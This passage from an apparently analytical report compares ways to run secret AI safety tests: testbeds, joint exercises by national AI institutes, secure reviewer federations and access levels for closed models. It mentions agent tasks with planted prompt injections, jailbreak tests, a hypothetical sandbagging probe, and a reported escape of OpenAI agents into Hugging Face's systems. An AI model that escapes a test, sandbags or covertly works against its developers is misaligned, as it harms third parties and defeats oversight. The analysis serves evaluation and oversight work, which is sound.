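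A central testbed therefore looks like the better choice for most secret safety tests. The law seldom prevents an evaluator from giving an operator its questions, though it often prevents a hospital from moving its records. The federated arrangement suits evaluators with private tasks, such as SecureBio, if they have their own machines and the model's weights are public. The evaluator would then run the model itself, as a hospital does, and no operator would hold its questions.

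### Finding mistakes in a test that nobody can see

Secrecy protects a test from memorisation, but it also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. They see only the description of the test and the scores, so they can't point out a wrong answer in the scoring key as they could if the questions were public.

A good description can still reveal a lot. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) specifies how AITE scores the public safety test. It assumes that an event is really taking place in 1 percent of cases and makes a false alarm 20 times as costly as a missed event. The formula then becomes:

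score = share of events missed + 1,980 × share of uneventful cases wrongly flagged

The 1,980 comes from 20 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01. A model that never reports anything scores 1, while one that catches every event but raises a false alarm in one uneventful case in 1,000 scores 1.98, nearly twice as bad. A fire service might well prefer the second model. NIST describes the consequence of a false alarm as a dispatcher having to review some images, so the two weights may be reversed.

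The example model's score of about 0.07 is also surprising under this formula, because a single false alarm in the 3,000-case test would add at least 0.66. Either the model raised no false alarms or NIST calculated the score in some other way. Outsiders can infer these two possibilities from the specification, but they would need the model's answers to tell which is correct. A testbed could publish the number of each type of error next to the score without revealing any of the questions.

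Unlike the public, a data provider that keeps a copy of its dataset can also check NIST's results by running a model with public weights on its own machine and comparing the scores. MedPerf's operators can similarly use reference models to check a hospital's results. If a hospital gets the wrong score when it runs a reference model on demonstration data, its installation is probably faulty. If the installation works but the model does unusually badly on the hospital's own records, the hospital may have labelled its scans wrongly or its patients may really be different, and only someone with access to the scans can tell which.

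### Who stays away, and which results go missing

Selective participation can mislead readers even if every published score is correct. AITE is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part. Readers can see which companies are missing from the leaderboard but not why. NIST can fill some of the gaps itself, since it intends to include open-source models and can run those without the developer's help, but it cannot do this for models whose weights are private.

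A developer could also submit many versions of a model and advertise the best. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly on a 641-question test, the size of AITE's smallest. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 should score nearly 4 percentage points above their true level through luck alone. NIST's rule that it publishes all results helps, because readers can count the versions. It would help more if NIST also limited how often a developer may submit, since a developer can learn a little about the hidden questions from each score.

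In MedPerf the gaps can come from the hospitals, which must approve each result before it leaves. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time at 24 hospitals and 60 percent of the time at eight others. Its average over all 32 is 82.5 percent. The eight hospitals might withhold their results for fear that the model's failure will reflect badly on their data. The published average would then rise to 90 percent.

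MedPerf's approval steps offer a way to detect this. Hospitals register their datasets, and administrators approve each pairing of dataset and model before the test runs, so the operator should know which results to expect. It could publish how many never arrived, along with any reasons the hospitals gave. This would not reveal invented scores. To detect those, the operator would need an on-site inspector or hardware that could certify which program had run on which data.

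Neither check covers hospitals that never join. Hospitals with small technical departments are probably under-represented, because taking part requires staff who can prepare the data and run the containers. A benchmark committee could compare the participants with hospitals in general, for example by size and country, and report which kinds are missing.

### A testbed for the energy sector

Testbeds for a single industry can tailor their tests to its dangers. In April 2026, the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed for AI models that help plan and run energy systems. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload a model and subject it to simulated attacks to estimate how likely it is to behave unsafely, leak private data or keep working after part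 of the system fails.

Mjölnir is closer to a safety evaluation than AITE's first tasks are, because it measures what an attacker could make a model do. It is open to electricity companies, technology suppliers, research institutions and other "qualified organizations". A power company could use it to compare two suppliers' products before buying one, if the suppliers let it upload them. The department promotes these comparisons as a service to users and does not mention a public leaderboard like AITE's. If there isn't one, companies may be more willing to look for weaknesses they would rather not advertise, but the public would learn less about which models are weak.

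### Two Senate bills

Two US Senate bills would give government AI testbeds a legal basis. Each was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, which is the latest action recorded in its text.

The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025*, which Senator Ben Ray Luján and four colleagues introduced on 7 May 2025, is the narrower of the two. It would have NIST and the Department of Energy build testbeds to find out whether they can develop measurement standards for AI systems that federal agencies use. A working group of at most ten people from government, companies and universities would first write a strategy covering subjects such as reliability, security, privacy and bias.

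The timetable is tight. If every step took as long as the bill allows, the two departments would sign an agreement after 180 days, form the working group 90 days later and receive its strategy a year after that. That would leave about three months to build the testbeds before the two-year deadline. The bill would let company representatives join the working group but would not require them to recuse themselves when it discusses standards for their own products.

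The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S.3952), introduced by Senator Todd Young and three colleagues on 26 February 2026, goes further. Section 102 would give the Commerce and Energy departments a year to set up a joint testbed programme with national laboratories, NAIRR and private companies. The programme would prioritise security weaknesses, including AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own and threats involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Another section would allow the departments to use the programme for research on new materials.

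Several of the bill's requirements would help evaluators with little compute. The departments would have to work out how much computing power AI tests need, look for ways to reduce it, and where practicable design versions of tests for high, medium and low budgets. One stated purpose of the programme is to encourage a "third-party ecosystem". But the bill offers its voluntary test programme to AI model vendors, and section 102 gives outside evaluators no right to use the testbeds or to test a model without the vendor's consent.

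S.3952 would also do more to protect vendors' secrets than to inform the public. Only the vendor and NIST could see material that the vendor provided and marked confidential, and the public could not obtain it through a freedom of information request. The bill expressly allows officials to publish combined results without names. If they published nothing more, the public might learn that three of ten models had helped a tester plan an attack, but not which three. The programme would end seven years after the bill became law.

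## Joint testing by national AI institutes

Several governments have tested AI models together by dividing the work among their national institutes. Their network, originally the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. It had published three joint exercises by October 2026, when Adan and colleagues looked for later ones and found none. The two 2025 exercises, unlike AITE's first tasks, tested whether models would help with crimes, leak private information or break into computers.

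An earlier proposal would also have included companies. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed that AI developers and third-party evaluators form one body. They listed only six known outside evaluators of large-scale risks in September 2023, and argued that the field lacked variety, independence and coordination. The consortium would have acted as an intermediary between evaluators, developers and regulators, much as PlanetLab Central did between researchers and hosts.

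The network has a narrower membership, limited to government institutes and offices. This prevents developers from using membership to influence tests of their own models, but it also excludes independent evaluators such as SecureBio.

### The three exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (language tests) | Two unnamed models in each strand |
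| Subject | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; cybersecurity | Agents: leaks and fraud in nine languages; cybersecurity |
| Leads | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Singapore (leaks and fraud); United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |
| Others that ran models | Not documented | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office |

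In the November 2024 pilot exercise, the American institute ran the 14-language benchmark and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

For the language tests of February 2025, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists their topics as privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing platform. A third model rated each response as acceptable or not. People at the institutes then judged the responses too, and their verdicts took precedence.

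One model gave acceptable responses 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other 73.7 percent. Vij and colleagues do not identify which model got which score. Results in every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest, especially outside English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

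Canada's institute found a mistake in the common test that shows why local knowledge matters. One prompt about infringing copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model that helped a Canadian user copy it would have done nothing wrong. The Canadian team could report the problem only after the prompt had become part of the test.

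### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

The exercise of July 2025 gave models tools and tasks to carry out. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe three kinds of task in the strand on leaks and fraud:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes only if it refuses outright.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent reads contains a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it does the job and ignores the instruction.
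- The user asks for something harmless but leaves out a detail that matters. Several contacts might share the recipient's name, for example. The agent passes if it asks which one or finishes the job safely.

The tools only simulated their effects, so no agent could actually send money or publish a password. This protected people such as the owner of the damaged web server from harm. It also made the tests less realistic, and a few agents wrote that they seemed to be in a simulation.

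Each language had 156 tasks. Most came from public benchmarks, but Kenya's institute wrote ten new ones about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, along with the tools those tasks required. On average across the languages, the larger, closed-weight model passed 46 percent of tasks and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23 percent.

The smaller model's 77 percent failure rate is not a rate of dangerous behavior, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. Many of the differences between languages could also be due to chance, because with only 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate near 46 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

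### What the cybersecurity tests cost

The cybersecurity strand is more informative about compute. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two models with public weights on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79). They gave each model ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes) per attempt. One model could therefore use almost 3 billion tokens in a single set-up (119 tasks × 10 attempts × 2.5 million).

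Both models got little benefit from more than a million tokens, so most of that budget would have been wasted. Doubling the limit to 5 million made almost no difference to the one model the institutes tried it on. GPT-6 Astra's later successes on Epoch AI's mathematics problems suggest this result may not hold for stronger models.

Seah and colleagues found that repeating the tests reduced the uncertainty in the average success rate over the first five attempts, after which it levelled off. On about half of the Intercode tasks, however, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Five attempts may therefore be enough to compare two models' averages, but an evaluator who needs to know whether a model can ever complete a particular attack should ask for more.

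Small changes in the set-up could also make an evaluation exceed its compute budget. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python programs, the models usually found another way to run them, but used far more tokens. Seah and colleagues report that token use on Intercode rose by 604 million for one model (a 13-fold change) and by 372 million for the other (a 120-fold change). An operator that fixed an allocation from a trial run could easily leave an evaluator short of compute if the software changed afterwards.

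### Who led and who ran the models

Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did in each exercise. There were ten members in the first two exercises and nine in the third, which the United States did not join, so they had 29 records. Seven of these contain no role at all, because the report on the pilot names only its three leads. The other 22 break down as follows. Each figure is out of the exercises in which the institute has a documented role, and institutes with the same totals share a row:

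| Institute | Ran models | Led | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore; United Kingdom | 3 of 3 each | 3 of 3 each | 3 of 3 each |
| Japan; United States | 1 of 2 each | 1 of 2 each | 1 of 2 each |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | None | 2 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | None | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | None | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | None | None |
| Kenya | None | None | 1 of 2 |
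| Canada | None | None | None |

Every institute that led an exercise, or a strand of one, also ran models in it. Japan is a partial exception, because it repeated the tests in Japanese while Singapore ran the main ones. An institute could also run models without leading, as Australia did in both of its documented exercises.

Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs, though Kenya's part in the design grew. In February 2025 it judged and analysed the Kiswahili (Swahili) responses, and in July it also wrote its fraud tasks. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, and the scoring followed Singapore's framework. Of the four non-lead institutes that contributed to the design of the July exercise, only Kenya did not run models.

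Adan and colleagues caution that a blank in their records means only that the published report mentions no role, and reports may describe the leads' work more fully than everyone else's. An institute may also have chosen to specialise. Canada is wealthy, so its similar position suggests that national income does not explain the whole pattern, but the documents do not show whether Canada wanted to run models.

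A lack of computing power probably doesn't fully explain Kenya's case either. The Kiswahili tests of leaks and fraud took 312 runs, one for each task on each of the two models. France ran the entire benchmark on a model it hosted itself. The cybersecurity tests were much larger, and a shortage of machines could well have kept a small institute from taking part in them.

### Where the automated judges went wrong

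Two AI models graded the agents in the July exercise. One model's pass-or-fail grades differed from those of human reviewers in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other's differed in 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most task types.

The judges were usually too lenient. In some cases an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while a judge sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished.

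A judge's errors can change the pass rate a lot if most of them are in the same direction. Suppose people pass 40 of 100 runs, and a judge wrongly passes 25 runs and wrongly fails five. The pass rate based on the judge's verdicts would be 60 percent. An evaluator who could not afford human reviewers would then describe the agent as much safer than it is. The published pass rates avoid this error because they use the human verdicts.

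Adan and colleagues point out that the scoring worked worst in the languages of participants with the least control over it. Kenya had no documented model runs, and no Indian institute took part, although the exercise covered Telugu and Hindi. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of authority caused the scoring problems.

The February exercise weakens the connection further, because the judge disagreed with people most often about Japanese, at 18.9 percent, even though Japan was one of the leads. Telugu came next at 15 percent, while Kiswahili was not among the six languages above 5 percent. The July results also have technical explanations. One of the judges supports only English, according to its developer, and one of the agents answered Telugu tasks in Telugu only about half the time.

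The results also do not show that judges became much less reliable between February and July. Agents' actions are harder to assess than written answers. After feedback from the February exercise, the organisers also removed the judges' verdicts from the main sheet that human reviewers filled in, so that reviewers would not be influenced by them. Some of the earlier agreement may have come from reviewers who had seen the judges' verdicts.

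### The case for a lead institute

An evaluator can compare languages or models only if the rest of the test stays the same. Raising a model's temperature setting, for example, makes its output more random. In the cybersecurity strand, raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 reduced one model's average Intercode score by about 39 percent. If Kenya had used one temperature and France another, they might have mistaken the effect of the setting for a difference between Kiswahili and French. Singapore prevented this by running the main tests itself and giving every institute the same instructions for judging responses.

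Having a lead institute also saves work. The July exercise needed about 1,000 translated tools, and the translators had to keep names consistent between the tasks and the software. Singapore had to set up the tests only once, and the other institutes could spend their time on translation and judgement, which require people who know the language.

The disadvantage is that every institute inherits the lead's mistakes. One Intercode puzzle told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, both models failed all ten attempts, and the agent could not download a file that a person could open in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40 percent of one model's failures and 13 percent of the other's. Institutes that all use the same faulty set-up will agree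 on wrong results. They discovered these faults because several of them examined the records of the runs.

The cybersecurity strand also shared control sensibly. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia first ran the same baseline to check that their systems were consistent, and then each changed different settings. A shared testbed could use this arrangement more widely. The operator would supply a standard test, and every evaluator would reproduce a small part of it before investigating its own questions. This takes more resources than having one institute run everything, but an evaluator that has reproduced the baseline no longer has to take the lead's results on trust.

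### Conditions for sharing control

Adan and colleagues turn their PAAI framework into five conditions for joint tests and access programmes, and apply them to Kenya's part in the July exercise:

| Condition | Was it met for Kenya? |
|---|---|
| Each participant leads at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its scoring | Partly. Kenya wrote tasks but did not lead a strand or set the scoring |
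| Each participant receives model access and compute directly | No. The tests ran on the lead's platform |
| Written terms, shared with participants, cover access, duration and renewal over several years | Not shown in the public record |
| Tasks reflect the risks where participants live, and the organisers check automated judges in each language | Partly. Kenya added regional tasks, but the judges did badly in Kiswahili |
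| Participants may publish separately and keep using the datasets and tools | Partly. Kenyan staff were co-authors, but they had no documented right to rerun the tests or reuse the materials |

The easiest improvement would be to put the terms of access in writing. A participant that knows it will have access for three years can plan to test a developer's next model, even with a small allocation. The terms would also have to cover what happens when a developer withdraws a model, since a lead institute cannot promise access it does not control.

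Leading the work on a category of harm would be the most demanding condition. An institute with four staff might not want to write, defend and maintain a scoring system for ten countries. Leadership could rotate, or a small institute could share a category with a larger one, as long as the small institute still made the final decision about what counts as harm in its own country.

Seah and colleagues found the weakness by comparing both judges with human reviewers in every language. As part of the condition about judges, an operator should also decide in advance how much disagreement it will accept. Above that limit, the operator would have to pay people to score the test. For an evaluator working in Kiswahili, that money could be worth more than additional machine time.

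Kenya could have repeated the February 2025 language tests more easily than the table suggests. Singapore published the datasets on Moonshot, and both models had public weights, so Kenya would have needed staff and suitable machines but little permission. A shared testbed could supply the machines, but it would help less with the July tests because the larger model's developer still controlled access to that model.

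### A federation of secure reviewers

In May 2026, researchers at Oxford proposed another way to divide sensitive work among institutes. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) begins with a problem at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. A company may claim in a paper that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but keep the test questions secret because they are dangerous. Readers then cannot check the claim.

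Under the proposal, authors would list every safety claim and choose one of three levels of disclosure. By default, they would publish what others need to rerun the test. If publication would be dangerous, they would let confidential reviewers see the material. If they refused even that, they could still mention the result as background, but could not use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release.

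A "federated colloquium" would handle the confidential reviews. Its hosts would include national AI institutes, independent evaluators such as METR and the Center for AI Safety, and secure university laboratories. The conference's senior organisers would assign each paper by subject, so a claim about biological weapons might go to an institute with biologists and one about hacking to METR. The host would know who the authors were, but the reviewers would see the material without names. They would work inside the host's secure system, which would log their access and prohibit local copies. The outcome would be a public statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supported the claim.

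Vishwarupe and colleagues prefer several hosts because a single host could run out of capacity, lack the right expertise or lose its funding after a change of government. They also see a risk that hosts would apply different standards and that authors would look for the most lenient host. Authors would therefore not choose their host, and a conference panel would compare a sample of the hosts' statements.

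That comparison would be of little use in the pilot, which would cover at most five papers per conference. If five hosts reviewed one paper each, nobody could tell a strict host from one that had received a weak paper. The panel could send the same paper to two hosts, but this would take more of the reviewers' time.

The proposal is also somewhat unclear about who makes the decision. In one appendix, a conference panel of five to seven people examines the material and writes the statement, while in another, the host's own panel writes it and the conference panel checks it for consistency. If a result were disputed, the authors would need to know whose judgement to challenge.

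### Would the federation give evaluators control?

The federation would check evidence that authors had already produced, so it would not meet the condition on leading part of the test. The authors, who may work for the developer, would choose the questions, method and scoring. Reviewers could limit what the paper concludes by saying that the evidence was too weak or that the claim should be narrower, but they could not investigate a danger that the authors ignored.

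Reviewers would have more direct access than Kenya did. In the example that Vishwarupe and colleagues give, the package includes all the test questions, the scores and instructions for reaching the exact version of the model. But they budget only 40 to 60 hours for each paper, shared among five to seven people, or about 6 to 12 hours per reviewer. That is enough time to read a method closely and find a flaw in the scoring, but it would seldom be enough to repeat a large test, let alone do the weeks of follow-up that UK AISI described in its early evaluations. The budget lists secure infrastructure, which the host would provide, but does not allocate compute for new runs.

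Reviewers would sign confidentiality agreements that end, without renewal, when the paper is published or rejected. Although they would serve for three years, they would have no continuing right to the model or the test questions. If the developer released a new version a month later, the reviewers could not repeat the test unless someone submitted another paper.

Matching papers to experts would help with adequacy. The proposal would also require authors to state which version of the model they tested, under what conditions and with how much uncertainty. But it has no rule about language, so a host chosen for its knowledge of fraud might not notice that an automated judge was unreliable in Kiswahili. The proposal names or anticipates hosts in the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, the European Union and India, as well as independent organisations and universities. Kenya could presumably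 become a host, but it would first need the secure systems that the proposal expects hosts to already have.

The proposal guards against conflicts of interest more strongly than NAIRR's matching committee does. Panel members would have to withdraw if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or had a funding relationship with the authors' organisation in the past two. Industry researchers could give advice but not vote. A shared testbed could use almost the same rules to decide which evaluators to admit.

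Publication is the weaker part, because the reviewers' statement would appear in the published paper. If the conference rejected the paper or the authors withdrew it, the public would presumably never see the reviewers' objections, and a company could then make the same claim on its own website. To prevent this, the authors would have to agree before the review began that the host could publish its statement whatever happened to the paper, with dangerous details removed.

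## Testing closed models: whose machines they run on

A testbed can provide an evaluator with machines, but not with a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. To test one, the evaluator can query it on the developer's servers, run it on the testbed if the developer places the weights there, or work inside the developer's own systems.

| Where the model runs | Tests it allows | Who can watch or interrupt | What could leak |
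|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers, queried from the testbed | Questions and agent tasks, plus any extra functions the developer offers | The developer, which can record the queries and close the account | The evaluator's questions |
| On the testbed | Almost anything, including reading and altering the model's internals | The operator, and any contributor with a right to preempt | The weights, and with them the whole model |
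| Inside the developer's systems | Tests of the model and checks of training records and internal monitoring | The developer, which controls the building and the devices | The developer's trade secrets and the evaluator's methods |

When an evaluator queries a closed model on the developer's servers, the developer's machines run the model. The testbed supplies the supporting infrastructure, such as the simulated network that an agent attacks and the storage for its logs. Ordinary processors can handle most of that, so the evaluator makes little use of the testbed's graphics processors and mainly needs money or model credits.

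The developer could also change the model partway through a test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need stable access to one version, even after the developer replaces it, so that others can repeat the result.

Placing the weights on the testbed solves that problem and keeps the developer from seeing the test questions. But developers have the most reason to refuse this arrangement, because they cannot recall stolen weights the way they can cancel a stolen password. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note that Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and that the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

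### Shared access to a public model's internals

When a model's weights are already public, a testbed can give many people white-box access at once without risking theft of the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service led by Northeastern University with National Science Foundation funding, does this for large models. NDIF keeps a model loaded on its own processors. A researcher sends it a short program that specifies which internal values to read or change while the model answers a question. NDIF runs the program and returns the requested values. The changes affect only that researcher's request, so several people can use the same copy of the model.

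Sharing one copy of a model saves a lot of hardware. A model with 405 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, so loading it requires at least 11 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Twenty groups would need 220 processors to run a copy each, but only 11 if they were willing to take turns on one copy. An evaluator who wanted to retrain the whole model would still need a separate copy. The operator decides which models to load.

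A developer could offer the same kind of service for a closed model while keeping the weights on its own servers. But a model's internal values reveal much more about it than its answers do. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which people used access to such values to recover some of a model's parameters. They also report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on closed models.

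### Three levels of access

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which they match to a standard mentioned in the code. The levels are cumulative:

| | AL1: "best practice" | AL2: "state of the art" | AL3: "more innovative" |
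|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to the model** | Query it, read its reasoning, use versions without safety training, switch off safety filters | Retrain it on the evaluator's data, adjust how it chooses words, see the probability of each word | Read and change its internal activity, retrain it towards any goal, inspect the filters directly |
| **Information** | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests | Detailed description of the developer's test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports |
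| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Suitable for** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Models whose release depends on the result |

Access to word probabilities at AL2 can save a lot of compute. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts on average. Without the probabilities, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing that answer, since 1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95. With them, the evaluator could read off the figure of 0.001 after one query. The saving is smaller for long answers, because a model can phrase the same dangerous advice in too many ways for the evaluator to add up all their probabilities.

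Actual access has often fallen short of even the lowest level. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new methods or rerun tests that failed.

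The levels are only one interpretation of the code. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement and that they had to infer current practice from public documents. They also say a developer can mix levels, for example by giving deep access to the model but little information about its training.

### What could go wrong with each kind of access

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, after three workshops in late 2025. They consulted 39 experts in all, some of them from AI companies, and Google supported the project. They consider only closed models and non-government evaluators, and identify seven categories of risk:

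- model theft, which includes training a copy on the model's answers;
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one;
- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden flaw;
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safety controls;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- credential compromise, in which an attacker obtains an evaluator's login;
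- access persistence, in which an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends and an attacker exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the others. Their access–risk matrix then rates each kind of access against each risk. Four of its rows, turned here into columns, matter most to a testbed:

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals | Access to the machines that run it |
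|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | N/A | Low |
| Model manipulation | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |
| Jailbreaks | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access persistence | Medium | N/A | High | High |

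A "high" rating means that this kind of access is a primary route to the harm, which would be significantly harder to cause without it. It does not mean that the harm is likely. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and open to revision. They rate jailbreaks through ordinary queries as high, but many evaluators are supposed to attempt these, and in that case letting a jailbreak spread is more dangerous than finding it.

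The matrix covers threats to the developer's model, but not to the evaluator's secrets. Some of the recommended controls would make those secrets harder to keep. To prevent theft, for example, Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, which could show the developer what the evaluator is looking for. They assign each control either to the developer alone or to the developer and evaluator together. On a shared testbed, the operator could review the logs instead and tell the developer only about suspected theft.

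### One test at all three levels

Suppose a closed model solves 20 of 100 hacking tasks, and a group suspects it of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

At AL1, the group runs a version without safety training and reads its reasoning. If the model still solves 20 tasks and never mentions holding back, the group can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or hides its intentions well. In the matrix, this work falls under querying, where only jailbreaks are rated high.

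At AL2, the group retrains a copy of the model on worked solutions to 50 other hacking tasks. If the copy then solves 60 of the original 100, the model probably had much of the ability already, because 50 examples are unlikely to teach it that much. But the retraining also produces a better hacking tool. It counts as changing the model's internals, which is rated high for manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation and access persistence. The recommended controls include isolating the retraining from other systems and making logins expire automatically.

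At AL3, the group tells the model to do badly on some easy tasks and its best on others, and records the model's internal activity during both. It trains a simple program, called a probe, to tell the two apart, then runs the probe while the model attempts the hacking tasks. A strong signal would suggest sandbagging, though the probe might have learned to detect something else, such as the wording of the instruction. Reading internals has high risk ratings for theft and accidental exposure.

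The two frameworks seem to differ on retraining. Charnock and colleagues say that developers can provide AL2 today and that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues also place retraining at AL2, but find that the ability to change a model is the riskiest kind of access. The difference is smaller if the developer retrains a separate copy on its own servers and deletes it after the test, because other users would never use the altered model. The copy could still be misused for as long as anyone could query it.

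The labels are also unreliable. Hurel and colleagues borrow the three levels from Charnock and colleagues but put the model's raw reasoning at AL2 instead of AL1, so two parties could agree on "AL1 access" and expect different things. A testbed's contract with a developer should therefore list the functions the evaluator will get.

### Secure hardware and trusted intermediaries

Secure hardware could let a testbed run a closed model without being able to read its weights. Some processors can set up an enclave, a protected area whose contents stay encrypted to everyone else, including the machine's administrators. A test in an enclave would work roughly like this:

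1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the model on the test questions and release only the scores.
2. The testbed loads the program into the enclave. The processor issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program.
3. The developer checks the attestation, then sends the encrypted weights and the key that unlocks them inside the enclave. The evaluator does the same with the questions.
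4. The program runs, releases the scores and erases the rest.

The testbed's operator could still switch the machine off, and a contributor could preempt the job, but neither could copy the weights or the questions. Everyone would have to trust the company that made the processor and whoever checked the program for flaws.

MedPerf's cloud version already uses this kind of protection for medical models, but a frontier model is much larger and its weights are a far more attractive target. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves as a safeguard against theft, but their recommendation is not the result of a trial. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably have to become more efficient on large computations before developers can rely on them at scale. They also mention that enclaves still require all the parties to be online at the same time, which is inconvenient.

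Enclaves also suit fixed tests better than exploratory or white-box ones. A fixed set of questions needs one program, which the developer can check once. An evaluator following up surprising results may want to change the program several times a day, and the developer would have to approve each version. White-box tests are harder still, because the program would have to release the model's internal values, and enough of those could help someone reconstruct it.

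A trusted intermediary can deal with some of these problems by exercising judgement. It would either hold the weights and the questions, as NIST does in AITE, or run the enclave without seeing either. If an evaluator wanted to publish a transcript, the intermediary could decide whether it revealed a trade secret. It could also keep the evaluator's identity from the developer. The drawback, as with AITE, is that both sides must trust a single institution. A developer might prefer to invite the evaluators into its own building.

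### Embedded evaluators

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, OpenAI then let METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spend six days in its offices studying the agents' behaviour.

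A separate trial ran from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from each organisation. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

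In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic would let outside evaluators such as METR check whether it keeps its safety commitments and how well its models are aligned, meaning how far they act as people intend. On 12 September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised "employee level" access. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before they publish. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) summarises the principles.

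OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their tasks:

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), then probably test its monitoring |
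| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's task comes close to the white-box access to closed models that Charnock and colleagues could not find in January, but its main audience is the company whose models it examines.

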